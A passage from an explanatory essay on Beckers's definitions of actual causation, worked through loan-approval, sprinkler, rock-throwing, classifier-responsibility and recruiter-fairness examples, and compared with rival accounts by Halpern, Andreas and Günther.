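Relaxing the requirement helped in a different test, which used simulated loan applications and eight candidate graphs. When applicants could raise their savings directly, about 92% of them got advice that worked in every graph. When they couldn't, only 19 out of 1,000 did. Requiring actions to work in only half of the graphs raised that number to 202, and more people got their loans as a result.

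A causal graph doesn't show whether a particular person can raise her savings directly. Budde and colleagues point out that selling possessions to increase savings is a different action from earning more and letting savings grow, although both may produce the same figure on the application. They propose asking people beforehand which features they can change and how hard each change would be. In their experiments, ruling out the features that a person couldn't change often made it much harder to find advice that worked. It also revealed differences between social groups in how difficult and how realistic the advice was, which were hidden when the researchers assumed that everyone could make the same changes.

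## What caused the outcome: actual causes and fairness

Some outcomes have no short counterfactual explanation. For example, a loan applicant has an income of 250,000 and an initial deposit of 50,000. Her savings are 75,000 + 50,000 = 125,000 and her total is 875,000, so the bank approves her. If she had earned nothing, her deposit would still have given her savings of 50,000 and a total of 250,000, which is enough. If she had earned nothing but her savings had stayed at 125,000, the savings alone would have contributed 625,000. So no change to her income alone would have made the bank reject her, whatever else the speaker holds fixed. Lowering both her income and her savings could have, but an explanation becomes less useful the more changed variables it includes.

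Her income guarantees the loan, because any income above 225,000 does. But she can't learn from this sufficient explanation which other incomes would have left her in a worse position. Beckers defines actual causes to provide that information.

### When a value counts as a cause

The definition of an actual cause depends on whether one value can replace another. Suppose a sufficient explanation cites X = x and some other values W = w, and safeguards the variables N. Then x′ can replace x if X = x′ and W = w guarantee the same outcome without safeguarding any variables outside N (Definition 14). X = x rather than X = x′ is an actual cause of the outcome if X = x is part of a good sufficient explanation in which x′ cannot replace x (Definition 15).

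The applicant's income of 250,000 is a good sufficient explanation by itself, and only the decision needs safeguarding. An income of 200,000 can't replace it, because 200,000 isn't enough without savings. So her income of 250,000 rather than 200,000 caused her approval, even though she would also have got the loan on 200,000. An income of 230,000 could replace it, so 250,000 rather than 230,000 is not a cause. The distinction is useful to her if she is considering a lower-paid job. At 230,000 she could spend all her savings before applying, but at 200,000 she would have to keep more than 5,000.

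Beckers also defines optimal and direct causes. An optimal cause is a value that no other value could replace. In the loan model, no amount of money is an optimal cause of approval, because one dollar more would always do as well. A direct cause is part of a good explanation that safeguards only the outcome. This applicant's income is a direct cause of the outcome.

The replacement test matters most when a sufficient explanation would make terrible advice. Suppose a short circuit starts a fire in an office building (F = 1), the fire sets off the sprinklers (S = 1), and they put it out before the building burns down (B = 0). The equations are S = F and B = F ∧ ¬S. The fire is a good sufficient explanation of the building's survival, as long as nobody interferes with the sprinklers. The absence of a fire (F = 0) would also guarantee survival, even if the sprinklers failed. F = 0 can therefore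 replace F = 1 in the explanation, so the fire did not cause the building to survive.

The sprinklers did cause the building to survive. If they are on, it survives whatever happens to the fire, and if they are off, it may not. The fire caused the sprinklers to turn on. So one event can cause a second, which causes a third, without the first causing the third.

In Theorem 4, Beckers proves that every counterfactual explanation contains an actual cause. If different values for certain variables would have changed the outcome, then the actual value of at least one of them, or of several together, helped cause it. By Theorem 5, direct causes, actual causes and parts of good sufficient explanations are all the same if no input affects another. Assuming this would leave out the fire setting off the sprinklers, which the fire example depends on.

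### Two rock-throwers and a broken bottle

Philosophers test definitions of causation on cases with a backup. In the best known of these, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. The usual equations are:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws it: SH = ST.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit: BH = BT and not SH.
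- The bottle breaks if either rock hits: BS = SH or BH.

Suzy's throw guarantees that her rock hits and the bottle breaks, whatever anyone does to Billy or his rock. Not throwing would not guarantee a broken bottle in the same way, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, but this is harder to show because his throw also guarantees a broken bottle if nobody interferes with his rock. His rock hits in some cases and not in others, and a safeguarded variable must take one exact value. Adding Suzy's throw to the explanation would settle the value, but it would also make Billy's throw unnecessary.

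The requirement to fix exact values is needed here, because Billy's throw would count as a cause if only the outcome had to stay the same. The same requirement seemed too strict earlier, when it ruled out the advice to earn 200,000.

It still has a drawback. The fortunate applicant's deposit of 50,000 would have secured the loan at any income, as long as nobody touched her savings. But the deposit doesn't fix her savings at one amount, and the deposit becomes redundant once an explanation also cites her income. Her income is therefore a cause of the loan and her deposit isn't, although either would have been enough.

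Beckers later found a case that his definition gets wrong. Suppose Suzy doesn't throw, and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. With the equations above, one good explanation is that Suzy didn't throw and Billy did, with both hits safeguarded. But Suzy's throwing would also have guaranteed a broken bottle, with only her own hit safeguarded. Throwing can replace not throwing, so her failure to throw is not a cause.

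We can add a variable for whether Suzy's aim is accurate, so that her rock hits only if she throws and her aim is accurate. Not throwing still guarantees that her rock doesn't hit. But throwing no longer guarantees either a hit or a miss, so it also leaves open whether Billy's rock hits. Throwing therefore can't replace not throwing, and Suzy's failure to throw becomes a cause of the bottle breaking. Yet because Billy threw, the bottle would have broken regardless of whether Suzy threw or was accurate.

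In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) calls this result undesirable but points out that it arises only if accuracy is a variable inside the model, which he thinks is arguably not the best choice. This defence is weak because Suzy obviously has to aim well to hit the bottle, and adding that obvious fact to the model shouldn't turn someone who did nothing into a cause.

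### Causation in a simplified model

The new definition uses equations that can allow more than one value for a variable. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2024) gives the example of a patient who receives no treatment and doesn't recover. A standard causal model must contain a background factor that determines whether she would have recovered with treatment, whereas a nondeterministic model can allow both possibilities.

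To test for a cause, one may simplify the model by removing arrows from its causal graph. A variable that loses one of its causes can then take any value it could have taken under some value of the lost cause. One may remove an arrow only if no other route remains from the lost cause to the variable, and the variable's remaining causes, at their actual values, still guarantee its actual value. X = x is an actual cause of the outcome if, in the original model or some simplification of it, the outcome might have been different had X been different.

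In the original story, Suzy's hit alone guarantees that the bottle breaks, so we can remove the arrow from Billy's hit to the bottle. In the simplified model, the bottle breaks if Suzy's rock hits, and otherwise it may or may not break. If she hadn't thrown, the bottle might not have broken, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw doesn't affect the outcome in the original model, and every permitted simplification disconnects his throw from the bottle.

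When Suzy doesn't throw, the arrow from her hit to Billy's hit has to stay, because Billy's throw alone doesn't determine whether his rock hits. If she had thrown accurately, her rock would have broken the bottle, and if she had missed, Billy's would have. The bottle breaks either way, so the extra variable no longer makes a difference.

| Candidate cause of the broken bottle | 2022 definition | 2025 definition |
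|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw, when both throw | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw, when both throw | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Suzy not throwing, when only Billy throws | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| The same, with accuracy as a variable | Cause | Not a cause |

Beckers says the two definitions give almost identical verdicts. The verdicts match on every example in his 2021 paper, where he first developed a nearly equivalent version of the 2022 definition. They also match on the fire and the fortunate applicant, including the odd verdict on her deposit. He presents the accuracy case as a rare exception.

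Beckers's reason for defining actual causation has changed more than his verdicts on what counts as a cause. In 2022 he justified actual causes as guides to action. In 2025 he justifies them because they help in learning a causal model, since a claim that one event caused another can rule out models in which that connection is missing. The new definition is less direct as a guide to action. It makes the fortunate applicant's income a cause because, in a model without the arrow from savings to the loan, the bank might have refused her with an income of 200,000, though in the real model it would have approved her. She would still need to be told that "might" refers to the possibility of spending her savings.

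Planning with nondeterministic models also requires care. Beckers's counterfactuals treat causes that actually produced a value as certain to produce it again. A later revision of *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that anyone who used such counterfactuals for policy would recommend tossing a coin to decide diplomatic relations between Switzerland and Luxembourg. The objection warns against misusing the definition but doesn't refute it. Policymakers should instead use Beckers's method for evaluating interventions without reference to what actually happened.

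### Can examples settle the definition?

Beckers has had a long dispute with the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of actual causation. *What Does It Take To Make A Difference?* (2025) shows that one of these definitions makes Suzy's throw a cause of Billy's throw, although the two children act independently. That definition lets us keep the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, forget who threw, and suppose that Suzy didn't throw. The equations then imply that Billy didn't throw either, since otherwise his rock would have hit. This is reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, which interventions are supposed to prevent.

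Andreas and Günther present their latest definition as a rival to counterfactual accounts. They start from a state that leaves open whether the cause and the effect occur, suppose that the cause occurs, and check whether the effect follows. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, Beckers (2026) proves that this definition always gives the same verdicts as one based on supposing that the cause didn't occur. Ackermans (2025) had already proved a similar result in *Factual Difference-Making is Equivalent to a Counterfactual Theory*.

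Beckers also argues that their verdicts on standard examples have shifted, so those examples can't serve as fixed evidence. Their recent definitions depend partly on what is normal or morally expected, and he tests this with two stories with the same structure. In one, a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. In the other, a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate. Most people would probably say that the trainee caused the outcome in both. By Beckers's account, the trainee assassin is a cause under the recent definitions but the trainee surgeon is not, because morality requires the supervising surgeon to be ready to step in.

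These arguments count against the rival definitions but don't support his own. His criticism of relying on intuitions also applies to him, since he rejected his 2022 verdict on Suzy's accuracy as counterintuitive. There is still no agreed definition of actual causation. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) discusses several proposals, including work by Beckers, and argues that no existing one should be treated as *the* definition.

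### Finding the causes of a classifier's output

Recent work on computing actual causes mostly follows Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, whose definitions are more widely used than Beckers's. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) uses Halpern's latest definition, which is the dependence with a witness that Beckers uses for counterfactual explanations. Deciding whether something is a cause in this sense is NP-complete, so probably no exact method is fast in every case. Earlier exact methods handled only yes-or-no variables and required all the equations.

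Reyd and colleagues settle for an approximate search whose precision the user can adjust. The user supplies the variables and their possible values, a way to test whether a change cancels the outcome (a simulator is enough), and a score for how close each change comes to cancelling it. The search keeps the most promising changes and builds on them. It also works when outcomes are partly random. In tests on one system of varying size and on small random models, it approximated the full set of causes. A serious limitation is that someone has to design a score for each new problem.

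Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, applies actual causes to a black-box classifier. In the paper's example, four yes-or-no inputs with the values 1, 0, 0, 1 produce the output 0. Changing the first input alone changes the output, so it gets a responsibility score of 1. Changing the second input changes the output only after two others have changed, and changing those two without the second has no effect. If no smaller set of other changes would work, the second input's score is 1/(1 + 2), or one third. By the same rule, if a classifier approved anyone with a high income or high savings, an applicant with both would get a score of one half for each. Computing these scores is intractable in general, even with yes-or-no inputs.

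Causes under Beckers's own definition should be easier to recognise in this setting. A tester can change a classifier's inputs independently, so by Theorem 5 these causes are exactly the values that appear in at least one prime-implicant explanation of the case. Tools that find those explanations would therefore find causes too, although listing all of them could take a long time.

### Fairness when nobody gets the job

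People also use explanations to judge past decisions. The most prominent causal test of fairness, counterfactual fairness, requires that the outcome not depend on a protected characteristic such as religion. Many researchers consider this too strict because some paths from the characteristic to the outcome may be acceptable, so they forbid dependence only along unfair paths. Beckers replaces dependence with actual causation. Under his Definition 18, a model is fair if there is no context in which the protected characteristic causes the outcome through a network made up entirely of unfair paths.

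He illustrates the difference with two recruiters. Billy rejects every religious applicant and Cindy rejects every non-religious one. The company hires only people whom neither rejects, so it hires nobody. With A for being religious, B and C for rejection by Billy and Cindy, and Y for being hired, the equations are:

B = A, C = not A, Y = not B and not C

Changing an applicant's religion never changes the outcome, so the process satisfies counterfactual fairness. But being religious guarantees rejection through Billy, whatever Cindy does. Being non-religious would not guarantee rejection through Billy, so it can't replace being religious. A religious applicant's religion is therefore an actual cause of the rejection, and the process is unfair under Definition 18. The same argument applies to non-religious applicants and Cindy.

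The older test misses this because the two prejudices cancel out. If only the path through Billy counted as unfair, the test would change the religion that Billy sees and leave Cindy's decision as it was. A religious applicant would then get the job, and the test would detect the unfairness. When both paths count as unfair, the test changes the religion that both recruiters see, and Cindy rejects the applicant instead. The test is flawed because the process now passes even though more of it is unfair.

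However, the example doesn't show that fairness requires Beckers's definition of actual causation in particular. If Cindy's decision stays at its actual value, the religious applicant's rejection does depend on religion. Halpern's definition therefore gives the same result, and so does a counterfactual explanation with Cindy's decision as the witness.

The verdict also depends on a disputed question about causation. The recruiters' equations have the same structure as a railway example from the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives at the same time either way. Most philosophers deny that flipping the switch caused the arrival. If they are right, and if the equations describe both cases correctly, religion only determines which recruiter rejects the applicant and doesn't cause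 the rejection. Beckers notes that people disagree about whether these equations model a railway switch well.

Whether the outcome is "unfair" depends on the complaint. Neither group does better, and no applicant lost a job that someone of a different religion would have got, so a test that compares outcomes between groups should find no difference. But each applicant can truthfully say that a recruiter rejected them because of their religion, and that is a reasonable ground for complaint even if someone else would have rejected them anyway.

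Beckers's verdict is also more useful for reforming the process. Suppose the company retrains Billy so that he stops rejecting religious applicants, but leaves Cindy as she is. It now hires every religious applicant and no others. Under counterfactual fairness, the process was fair before the retraining and is unfair after it, because one recruiter gave up a prejudice. Under Definition 18, the process was unfair from the start and remains so until Cindy changes too. The definition doesn't distinguish partial reform from none, because a single context in which religion causes the outcome along an unfair path makes the whole model unfair.
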